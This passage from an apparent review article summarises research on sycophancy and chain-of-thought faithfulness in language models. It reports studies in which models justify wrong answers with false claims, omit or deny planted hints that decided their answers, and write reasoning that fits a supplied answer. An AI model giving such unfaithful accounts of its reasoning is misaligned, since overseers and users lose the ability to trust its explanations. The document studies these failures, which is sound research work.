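Without advice, the model was wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. The first two positions both come before the question but are in different messages, and their results differ by only 3 to 6 points. Earlier comparisons of the two messages often moved advice from the system message to the end of the user's message, and therefore mostly tested the effect of position.

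A bare note did the most harm when placed just before the answer, while an argument did the most harm when placed before the question. This may be because a bare "B" refers to nothing until the options appear, whereas an argument at the start can influence how the network processes the question and options. Causal masking prevents an argument placed after them from doing so. Ni did not test these explanations.

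The result for arguments is more reliable than the result for the bare note. With an independently written prompt, the error rate was 61.5 per cent when a false argument came before the question and 37.4 per cent when it came after the options, close to the original figures. For the bare note, the gap between those positions shrank from about 7 points to 2.5. Adding unrelated everyday sentences to the note reduced errors by 4 to 7 points, so the argument caused errors through its content and not just by adding text.

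The note's source and tone mattered about as much as its position. With a bare note after the options, the error rate was 49.9 per cent when the note came from the organiser and sounded confident, and 6.6 per cent when it came from another participant and sounded hesitant. Replacing the organiser with a named professor changed the error rate by less than 2 percentage points on average.

### Replaying a worked answer

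In a second experiment, Ni recorded the model's reasoning and answer to each question, then showed them to the model before the advice. The same text appeared either as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's solution. In other versions, Ni kept only the answer letter. Ni now always attributed the advice to "another participant".

This experiment relied on 100 questions that the model had answered correctly in three to five of the seven screening tests, because advice had more room to change those answers. The table shows how often the model ended up wrong after its recorded first answer had been right:

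| Text before the advice | No advice | Bare wrong note | Wrong note with false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Full solution, as the model's own | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| Full solution, as another participant's | 0.0% | 1.0% | 16.1% |
| Letter only, as the model's own | 3.7% | 8.4% | 30.9% |
| Letter only, as another participant's | 0.0% | 10.5% | 40.3% |

The full solution almost eliminated the harm from a bare note and roughly halved the harm from a false argument, regardless of who the prompt said wrote it. Ni found no reliable difference between the two attributions, but a difference of about 5 points could have gone undetected.

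The quoted solution was still the model's own reasoning in its own words. It may have been persuasive because it contained steps the model would take anyway. A solution written by another model or a person would better test whether authorship matters.

Replaying the model's earlier solution also made wrong answers harder to correct. When the first answer was wrong and no solution was shown before the advice, a bare note naming the right option led to a correct final answer 80.2 per cent of the time. Replaying the wrong solution as the model's own reduced this to 23.3 per cent, and quoting it as someone else's reduced it to 44.8 per cent. Part of the drop occurs because a model that sees its wrong solution is also less likely to correct itself without advice. After subtracting the no-advice rates, Ni still found a drop of 40 points when the solution was presented as the model's own and 32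 when it was quoted as someone else's. The likely ranges for these two drops are wide and overlap heavily, so the difference is only weak evidence that presenting a solution as the model's own makes correction harder.

Adding a supporting argument restored most of the corrections. With the model's own wrong solution in view, the correct option plus a true explanation produced the right answer 71.4 per cent of the time. A user who wants a model to reconsider will therefore do better to explain what is wrong than to just state the right answer. Arguments also help someone trying to mislead the model, since a false argument overcame the replayed solution much more often than a bare claim did.

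### What a written derivation adds

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied which part of an earlier answer protects against pushback. They replayed conversations with eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with one added line of user pushback. A matched control deleted only that line and still asked the model to answer again. The difference between the two separates the effect of the pushback from the model's ordinary tendency to change its answer.

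One experiment used 240 short moral stories and planted earlier replies containing a bare verdict, a rationale or a longer rationale. The baseline was how often the second answer would differ if the model ignored the first. When the planted answer was one the model itself rarely gave, a bare verdict cut switching to 53 per cent of that baseline, and a rationale cut it to about 40 per cent. These figures come from the control, so the models tended to keep the planted answer even when nobody argued for it.

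When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, including a rationale reduced the extra switching by only about 3 points on average compared with a bare verdict. Filler of the same length, which described careful thought but gave no argument, produced much of the same reduction. On moral questions, then, much of the effect that one might credit to the reasons seems to come from the appearance of deliberation.

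Huang and Zhang found a different result with arithmetic. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about a small program that updates two counters over many rounds, and gave it a planted answer with or without the correct round-by-round working. Pushback made the model abandon a correct answer more often, by 17 to 32 percentage points when it was shown only the final value and verdict, and by 4 to 6 points when it was shown the full working. Working that contained an error in one round also protected the resulting wrong answer, reducing the effect of two kinds of challenge by 29 and 41 points compared with a bare wrong value.

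Sonnet 4.6 could still distinguish faulty working from correct working to some extent. Under those two challenges, it corrected the faulty working in 57 and 38 per cent of replies and abandoned the correct working in only 6 and 4 per cent. This is weaker evidence than Ni's result because the experiment used only 21 combinations of program length and threshold, and the protection from correct working was no longer clear on fresh problems.

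A visible answer need not prevent a model from correcting itself after pushback if the model solves the problem again instead of deciding whether to defend what it wrote. When users challenged Sonnet 4.6's own answers, the share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched answers without calculating. It abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones when faced with an opposing opinion.

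### Ownership, argument and presence

Kumaran and colleagues found that attributing an answer to another model removed its anchoring effect, while Ni found that attribution barely mattered. The most likely explanation is that Gemma received only a letter, so the attribution was the main basis for keeping or rejecting the answer. Qwen received a full solution, whose steps supported the answer under either attribution.

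Ni's letter-only results fit this explanation, though weakly. When the model faced a false argument, the letter reduced errors from 40.2 to 30.9 per cent if it was presented as the model's own answer, and had no effect if it was presented as another participant's. But the length limit cut off about a fifth of the replies in the second condition. Once Ni allowed for those replies, the other participant's letter could have either increased or reduced errors. A clear answer would require testing letters and full solutions under both labels, with a length limit that lets every reply finish.

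Gemma sometimes failed to change an obviously wrong letter, which suggests that an earlier answer has some effect just by being in the context. But its presence can't be the whole explanation, because the same letter lost its influence when the prompt attributed it to another model. An argument adds to the effect when the model can follow its steps, whether those steps are right or wrong.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to current assistants. Ni's results come from one model that is unusually easy to sway. Ni cites work by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and under 1 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Some of the answer keys were also doubtful. When Ni kept only questions whose keys passed a check by another model, replaying the tested model's own solution reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 15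 points instead of 22, and it no longer reliably reduced the effect of a false argument.

Most of these experiments also used multiple-choice or yes-or-no judgments and gave the model little room to reason. Gemma wrote one letter, and Qwen wrote a few sentences. In a long piece of work, a model has more chances to notice an early mistake, but it may also have built many later steps on it. The o1-preview result is the main evidence that a visible answer can still influence a model despite hidden reasoning, and it comes from an early reasoning model choosing between two latitudes.

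## Studies of the reasons written to fit a given answer

Most of the experiments described so far counted answers. Other studies test whether the model wrote its rationale to fit an answer that something else had determined. Researchers can rarely tell this from a single rationale, because a good argument for an answer reads much the same whether it led to the answer or followed it. They therefore compare the rationale with other evidence, such as the model's reply to a question about the same fact in a separate conversation.

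### False support for a wrong first word

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for which any specific justification for the wrong answer must be false. In the first set, the question was whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and every number was. In the second, it was whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, it was whether any series of flights led from one city to another, given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, and none did.

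Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions. Both models began more than 95 per cent of their replies with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was right 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 17 per cent, and they gave a justification for every wrong answer. In one reply, GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked in a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. The researchers checked each model's other false claims in the same way, and ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own as wrong and GPT-4 87 per cent. They use the term "hallucination snowballing" for this pattern of justifying a wrong answer with claims that the model can separately identify as false.

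Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of the false claims. The evidence from the prime numbers is weaker than the rest, because the right reply to every follow-up question was "no". A model with a tendency to answer "no" would both deny that a number is prime and reject the factor it had proposed. That tendency can't explain the results on senators and flights, where the models wrongly answered "yes".

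Many of the wrong first words probably came from answering before working through the problem, since testing a large number for primality takes many steps. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models answered all the senator questions correctly, and their error rates fell to 10 per cent or less on primes and 30 per cent or less on flights. But about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong replies contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning can lead to further false claims, just as a wrong answer at the start can. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, and then invented the third.

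*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a related pattern between consecutive claims in long factual replies from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. The factor fell to between 1.08 and 1.71 when the analysis included only replies that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which excluded topics the model knew nothing about. The factor also rises if a model makes fewer errors after correct claims, so larger models do not necessarily write more false claims. Neighbouring errors may share a cause, such as a difficult part of the topic.

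### Hints that change the answer and go unmentioned

A reader can check a rationale for false factors, but it is harder to notice when a rationale with nothing false in it leaves out what decided the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated such omissions in 2023 by adding text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the suggestion significantly shifted the models' answers, yet their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned it, even though they wrote the reasoning before the answer.

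Later researchers built on this demonstration by measuring how often rationales mention a planted hint that changed the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this for reasoning models in 2025. They found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 39 per cent of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same kind. The rates in *Lie to Me* are hard to compare with that figure because the two studies used different questions, hints and methods of detecting a mention.

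Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable than any single percentage. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models were more likely than earlier models without reasoning training to mention a cue that influenced their answers. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the model that judged the replies, the rates changed by similar amounts for every model.

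Some reasoning models mention the hint only in their hidden thinking. *Lie to Me* counted mentions in the thinking and in the visible reply separately, and found that in several models the reply almost never mentioned a hint that the thinking had acknowledged. The count relied on keywords, so it shows the direction of the gap better than its size. The gap suggests that even when a model reasons before answering, the explanation it then writes can leave out important parts of that reasoning. In other cases the explanation is plainly misleading. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one.

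*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into models' hidden thinking, with sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln", and checked whether the models disclosed them. The inserted thoughts changed the answers, and because the researchers had supplied this cause themselves, they knew what the explanations left out. When the thoughts were extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed them in 1.0 per cent of cases, the much larger Qwen3-235B in 17.9 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1 per cent. When the thoughts were plausible, Qwen3-8B disclosed them in 14.2 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 35.3 per cent.

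*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that many rationales are incomplete rather than invented. The researchers sampled several replies to each question and checked whether any mentioned the hint. With more samples, the share of questions with a mention rose sharply for hints attributed to a professor but hardly at all for hints in metadata. They conclude that the professor's hint shaped the reasoning every time, even when the text did not mention it.

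The rise alone doesn't establish this, because anything that sometimes appears in one reply is more likely to appear at least once in ten. The contrast between hint types is better evidence, although it could also arise if some types are more likely to be mentioned at random. The judging model was also unreliable, as only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones.

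### The same answer to opposite questions

Hint studies need to plant a cue that pushes the model toward an answer, because the researchers have to know what influenced that answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided the need for a cue by asking each question in both directions. If two values differ, "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" must have opposite answers. A model that applied the same facts and the same rule to both would answer "yes" once and "no" once. If it regularly gives the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time, the facts or the rule must have changed between the two arguments.

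One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". It also answered "no", incorrectly, to the reversed question, giving as its reason that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. In 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99 per cent of the time and to the second 63 per cent of the time.

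The full test had 4,834 pairs on subjects such as locations and film release dates, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean toward "yes" or "no" across that whole type of question, and the less accurate answers had to go in the direction of the lean. These rules exclude most isolated slips. Arcuschin and colleagues call the resulting pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation. The table gives the share of pairs that met the rules for ten of the models:

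| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents just two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguous questions could account for much of the rate in the most faithful models, but not most of GPT-4o-mini's 13 per cent. The base version of Llama had a higher rate than the instruction-tuned one, which suggests that training to please users is not the main cause.

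Thinking for longer did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate rose slightly when the researchers raised its thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the lower limit, the model declined to answer at least once on 27.1 per cent of the questions, usually for lack of information. With the higher limit, it did so on only 6.5 per cent, and sometimes made up reasons for a "yes" or "no" instead.

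Recall could produce the same pattern without any rationalisation, because reversing a question might lead a model to remember a different release date, which might then determine its answer. Across the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the argument didn't in a median of 52 per cent of those pairs, so recall could explain many of them. In a median of 18 per cent, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, as Gemini did with the river. Recall can't explain those cases, but Arcuschin and colleagues still say they have not established what caused what.

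They also found correct answers that the stated reasoning did not support. One problem from the Putnam mathematics competition asks for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its non-thinking mode, tried a single example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then referred to a "careful examination" that does not appear in the reply and concluded, correctly, that only *n* = 1 works. In a separate chat, the same model classified this step as invalid, much as GPT-4 had rejected its own factors.

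### One-sided reasons when the model is already sure

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers computed how much probability a model gave to each option before it reasoned. If most of the probability went to one option, they counted this as a strong belief. The model then wrote its reasoning and chose an answer.

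When Mistral-7B had strong beliefs about the answers to everyday-knowledge questions, it tended to write shorter rationales that focused on the option they supported, gave fewer reasons against the others, and more often ended up supporting its original choice. This resembles confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs. But easy questions also produce strong beliefs and need less argument, so the correlation can't show whether bias or the easiness of the questions explains the pattern.

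Wan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having one model answer from another's rationale. They selected questions where the rationale supported a different answer from the one the reading model preferred. OLMo2-7B followed Mistral's rationale 78 per cent of the time when its own belief was weak and 50 per cent when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83 and 51 per cent. The reading model had not written the rationale, so when it did not follow it, the reason can't be that it had written a weak argument. High confidence also made models less susceptible to planted numbers in Owusu and Feldman's experiments, and here it seems to have made them less responsive to arguments, including some that would have corrected a mistake.

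### Reasoning written backward from a supplied solution

Developers sometimes create training text by having a model write reasoning toward a supplied answer, as in the RAVR method described earlier, because they have many questions with good answers but few written derivations. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied how this affects the reasoning. A model trained on this text may pick up a confident, direct style that works only when the answer is already known, though it will have to reason without the answer.

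Lexical anchoring, one of three measures of the answer's influence, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning. It gives rarer words more weight and excludes words that were already in the question.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much seeing the answer helps a model predict each next token of the reasoning:

trajectory anchoring = average of (uncertainty about the next token without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

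If the uncertainty about a token is 2 bits without the answer and 1.5 bits with it, the token contributes 0.5 bits to the score. A text can score highly without containing any words from the answer, as long as the answer makes the text easier to predict.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer:

probabilistic anchoring = (surprise at the answer without the reasoning − surprise with it) ÷ surprise without it

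If the reasoning cuts the average surprise from 2 bits per token to 1.2, the score is 0.4. Sound reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score does not by itself indicate rationalisation. Peng and colleagues treat only unusually high values as a warning sign.

They took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a small Qwen model write reasoning for prepared answers under different instructions. They then rescaled the scores against reference texts, with reasoning written without the answer at the low end and a copy of the answer at the high end:

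| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to reach the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

When the researchers told the model to hide the answer, slightly fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the answer had more influence on each next token. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, which makes the bear harder to forget. On their account, the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid writing it. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. The researchers describe their method as telling the model to ignore the answer, but their prompt told it not to reveal the answer until the end. A model can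 follow that instruction and still use the answer throughout, so the result may not apply when a model is told to ignore the answer.

In the skeleton method, the model first writes an outline, which gives it something other than the answer to follow. Each step in the outline has one of eight labels, such as "planning", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description without results. A step might read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the outline. The method weakens the answer's influence but doesn't remove it, because the model can see the answer in both stages.

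Peng and colleagues trained several models on reasoning from each method. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, after training on the plain version, 52.8 with the stronger warning and 56.3 with skeletons. It reached 59.5 when the skeletons came from a model that the researchers had trained to write them. On a test of longer conversations, the stronger warning lowered the score from 38.2 to 33.0, while the two skeleton methods raised it to 39.4 and 41.2.

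All of this training made Qwen3-8B much worse at competition mathematics. Its score on the AIME 2025 exam fell from 70.0 to 33.3 with plain reverse reasoning and to 44.2 with the best skeleton method. Seeing the answer may not be the main cause of the drop, because the training questions contained little comparable mathematics. The comparison also lacks a model trained on forward reasoning about the same questions, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from working backward.

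A smaller test on ArenaHard did include forward reasoning. Training on the best of three forward attempts gave a score of 46.7, compared with 44.0 for plain reverse reasoning, 48.2 for skeletons and 55.1 for the specially trained version. Showing a model a good answer therefore does not always produce better training text than letting it reason from the question alone.

### Deriving 18 and then writing 36

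Reverse generation can produce strange text when the supplied answer is wrong. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic examples of pupils' errors for testing AI tutors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem, the right answer and a pupil's wrong answer, and told it to write the work of a confident seventh-grader who makes one mistake and never goes back to check.

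In one problem, a saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of the rest at a third. She has five left, and the question is how many she started with. Claude correctly worked backward from 5 to 10 to 12 and then calculated 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18. The pupil's answer was 36, so Claude added "Wait, that's not right" and wrote 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36. The second calculation only reorders the first, so it also equals 18.

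Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". In another example, Claude correctly found that a package held 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 to reach the required 4, although nothing in the problem gives a 6. They used a model to grade how realistic the 26,584 traces were, and 23.8 per cent received the lowest score. That score also covers traces with broken arithmetic or logic throughout, so correct-then-fudge alone is less common. Claude was following an instruction to reach the wrong answer, so these cases show what a forced rationale can look like but give little evidence of how often a model writes one unprompted.

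The fudge is easy to see here because the right answer appears before the wrong one, but it is less obvious in other traces. One problem asked how fast a driver must go for the rest of a trip. Claude correctly found 90 miles per hour, then settled on 60 because the driver had already been going at that speed. The grading model accepted this as a mistake a pupil could believably make.

Ikram and colleagues therefore also removed the last line of each trace and had a small Llama model, trained to continue pupils' work, fill in the answer. It reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9 per cent of the traces, although 67.3 per cent had received the top score for realism. Some of the failures were due to the Llama model, which reproduced the pupil's answer only 70.2 per cent of the time in a separate test on the original pupil work. Even so, the gap suggests that many of the realistic traces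 did not lead to the answer they were written to explain.

More capable models were often worse at continuing flawed work. When given a pupil's partial solution and told to preserve the mistakes, Claude Opus 4.6 still reached the right answer 70.4 per cent of the time and the pupil's answer only 21.6 per cent of the time.

### Reasons that fail to match a correct answer

A rationale can also be wrong when the stated answer is right. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, had models answer first and then explain, and looked for small changes to the question that spoil the explanation but leave the answer correct. Their method, MATCHA, inserts random tokens into the question, then uses the model's gradients to replace some of them with tokens that disturb the reasoning as much as possible and the answer as little as possible.

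In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After MATCHA had added stray fragments such as "amps-bal" to the question, a small DeepSeek model still gave the correct total of 16. But in its explanation, the model counted "Amps-bal" as another person with 2 balloons and got 18. It then wrote that 18 did not match the answer above.

On average across three test sets, Qwen2.5-7B gave right answers with faulty reasoning on 3.7 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and Llama-3-8B did so on 13.7 per cent. The changes made Llama's answer wrong on about 30 per cent of such questions. Much of the effect came from garbling the question in any way. On GSM8K, random insertions alone led Llama to give right answers with faulty reasoning at a rate of 10.0 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent for the full method.

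Jiang and colleagues present the results as evidence of post-hoc rationalisation. The results show that a correct answer can be followed by unsound reasons. But rationalisation predicts an explanation that fits the answer, and the balloon explanation did not fit. An explanation written to support 16 would have left out the imaginary person. The main experiments also have no reasoning-first version, so they can't show whether answering first makes explanations more fragile.

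### Explanation order and the question of cause

An explanation written before the answer seems likely to be more faithful than one written after it. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) had 75 models explain their answers both before and after giving them. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word.

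One question described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B answered with near certainty that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it answered with 94 per cent confidence that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish", which had changed its answer.

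A model that copied the whole question every time would get a perfect score if the measure only counted how many influential words the explanations mention. Siegel and colleagues therefore also measured whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. On all their measures, larger models tended to be more faithful than smaller ones from the same family. Models also tended to be more confident in their answers when they explained first, so fewer of the inserted words had a moderate effect on those answers.

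Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depended on it, which is possible only if the model wrote the explanation first. It is explanatorily faithful if it correctly reports what determined the answer, and an explanation written afterwards can do that too. Their test measures the second kind. A model can fail to mention a stray word that decided its answer even when it reasons in writing before answering. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes a similar point, that reasoning written after the conclusion was settled can still be faithful and reasoning written first may not have caused the answer.

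An explanation can also be useful without anyone knowing how the model produced it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which a second model predicts how the first will answer altered versions of a question, with and without seeing the first model's explanation. The "simulatability gain" is the increase in accuracy when the explanation is shown, so a rise from 70 to 80 per cent would be a gain of 10 points. The paper reports that explanations improve these predictions. This is good evidence that they contain real information about a model's behaviour, but that information could be about its general tendencies, even if the explanations are wrong about what decided a particular answer.

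*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that a model may use one process to reach an answer and a different one to explain it. On the second river question, Gemini may have leaned toward "no" and then found an argument for it, or the wording may have prompted the argument, which then led to "no". Both would produce the same text, so the text alone doesn't show which came first.

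The test suggested at the start, swapping the stated answer and comparing the rationales, works only when the answer comes first. A reasoning-first reply has no earlier answer to swap. To find out whether the answer was settled before the model stated it, researchers have to interrupt the reasoning and ask for an answer, or use probes and steering to examine the network's activations.

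## Measurements of when the answer is settled

Putting the reasoning first protects against a bad quick answer only if the reasoning can still change that answer. A model's answer may already be settled before it writes any reasoning, which is called pre-commitment. The written steps would then play no part in choosing it. In the answer-first car-wash reply, the opening "Walk" may have made the later text favor walking, or, if the model was pre-committed, it may only have expressed a preference that the question had already produced. In the second case, removing the word would change little.

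### Stopping the reasoning early

Forcing an early answer by interrupting the reasoning goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers asked the model for an immediate answer with none of the chain, then with the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If an early answer matched the final one, the rest of the reasoning had not changed it.

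The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. A changed answer was not always better. LogiQA, the logic test, ranked second to AQuA in how much answers depended on the reasoning, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only about 1 percentage point.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to models with hidden thinking. The researchers cut off the thinking after each sentence and asked for an answer. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions, and the model wrote 760 more tokens after the last change.

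Those averages hide large differences between the tasks. Forced answers often switched for a sentence or two and then switched back, so the researchers also counted only the changes that lasted. By that count, these are the shares of questions on which the answer changed at least once:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with a numerical answer | 76.5% | 62.5% | 85.4% |
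| Multiple-choice question | 33.0% | 26.9% | 36.4% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% |

The models almost never changed their choice of tool, but they usually changed their answers to maths problems, where the theory of lost computation predicts that written steps matter most.

The 760 tokens after the last change may still be useful, because a model that checks its work and finds no mistake also keeps writing without changing its answer. Nobody can tell which change was the last until the reasoning ends. However, Datta and colleagues trained a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input) to determine when to stop. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent, so the later checks seldom mattered on these questions.

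Forecasts seem to settle especially early. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events from a set of articles. They gave it an empty thinking block to make it answer immediately, then compared that answer with its most common answer when it could reason. The two matched on 67 per cent of questions in the main test set, and on 64 and 56 per cent in two sets that differed from its training data. The answers were short free text, so few of these matches can be luck. The model also stated almost the same confidence whether or not it had reasoned.

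Reasoning raised the forecaster's accuracy by 1.9 points in the main set. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4 per cent of cases and made the model more certain of the same wrong answer in 72 per cent. A forecast, like the estimates in the anchoring experiments, has few intermediate results to check, and the prompt may lack evidence that the model needs and can't get by reasoning more.

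The choice settled later in a task that needs planning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid drawn in text to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model reasoned and then chose one of four directions. The researchers also made it choose at many points during this reasoning. Its preferred direction stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through.

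The model's choice settled about halfway through the reasoning rather than being fixed at the start. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. By the last quarter, this had risen to 0.92. The preferred move switched six times on average before it settled. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice followed the inserted text. The first half of the reasoning therefore seems to have had a large influence on the choice. Even so, someone reading along would have learned the choice late, because in decisions where the text also announced a move, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

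*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found almost no early commitment to an answer. When models were stopped after the first reasoning step, their accuracy was less than 5 per cent of what it was after the full reasoning, and it rose gradually with each step. But when models were given a finished chain of thought to read, they tended to take the answer from its last line instead of working through the steps. Models may therefore depend on their reasoning while generating it, but make little use of the same reasoning when they read it with an answer included.

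### How forcing an answer distorts it

A forced answer may differ from the one the model would have reached on its own. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared two tests on 500 competition maths problems. In both, they stopped a model after 10 per cent of its reasoning. In one test, they added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model complete the sentence. In the other, they let it continue freely from the same point eight times.

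For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, at least six of the eight free continuations reached the right answer on 70 per cent of the problems, while the forced answer was right on only 34 per cent. One problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. All eight continuations gave the right answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another problem applied the function 2^x four times, starting from 1, and asked for the square root of the result. The continuations all gave 256, but the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value in the calculation. The gap appeared with five wordings of the added sentence, so it was not due to one awkward phrase.

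Wang and Zhu sum up the result as models knowing the answer before they can say it. The free continuations don't establish this, because the model can use them to finish its reasoning. Qwen3-32B solved 82 per cent of these problems in an ordinary attempt, so it would probably solve most of them from any early point, including the very beginning. Elsewhere Wang and Zhu call their measure "recoverability" and say it makes no claim about internal states, which is the safer reading. A model may settle on its answer earlier than forced answers suggest and later than free continuations suggest.

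This problem weakens some of the earlier results more than others. Forcing an early answer can easily produce one that differs from the final answer, but it is unlikely to produce a match by accident unless there are few options. The forecaster's 67 per cent is therefore hard to attribute to forcing. The frequent changes on maths problems and the low early scores in *The Last Word Often Wins* are less reliable, because some of those early answers may have been intermediate values like the 4 above.

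### Commitment as a lasting preference

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment through the model's own probabilities, so that it never has to write an early answer. For a yes-or-no question, they take the text so far and compute how likely the model is to continue with a phrase that means "yes" or one that means "no":

δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

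A δ of 2 means 88 per cent for "yes" and 12 per cent for "no", and a δ of −2 means the reverse. The answer counts as settled at the first token where δ favours the model's eventual answer, is at least 2 away from zero, and does not switch sides again before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the first token at which a reader could tell the answer.

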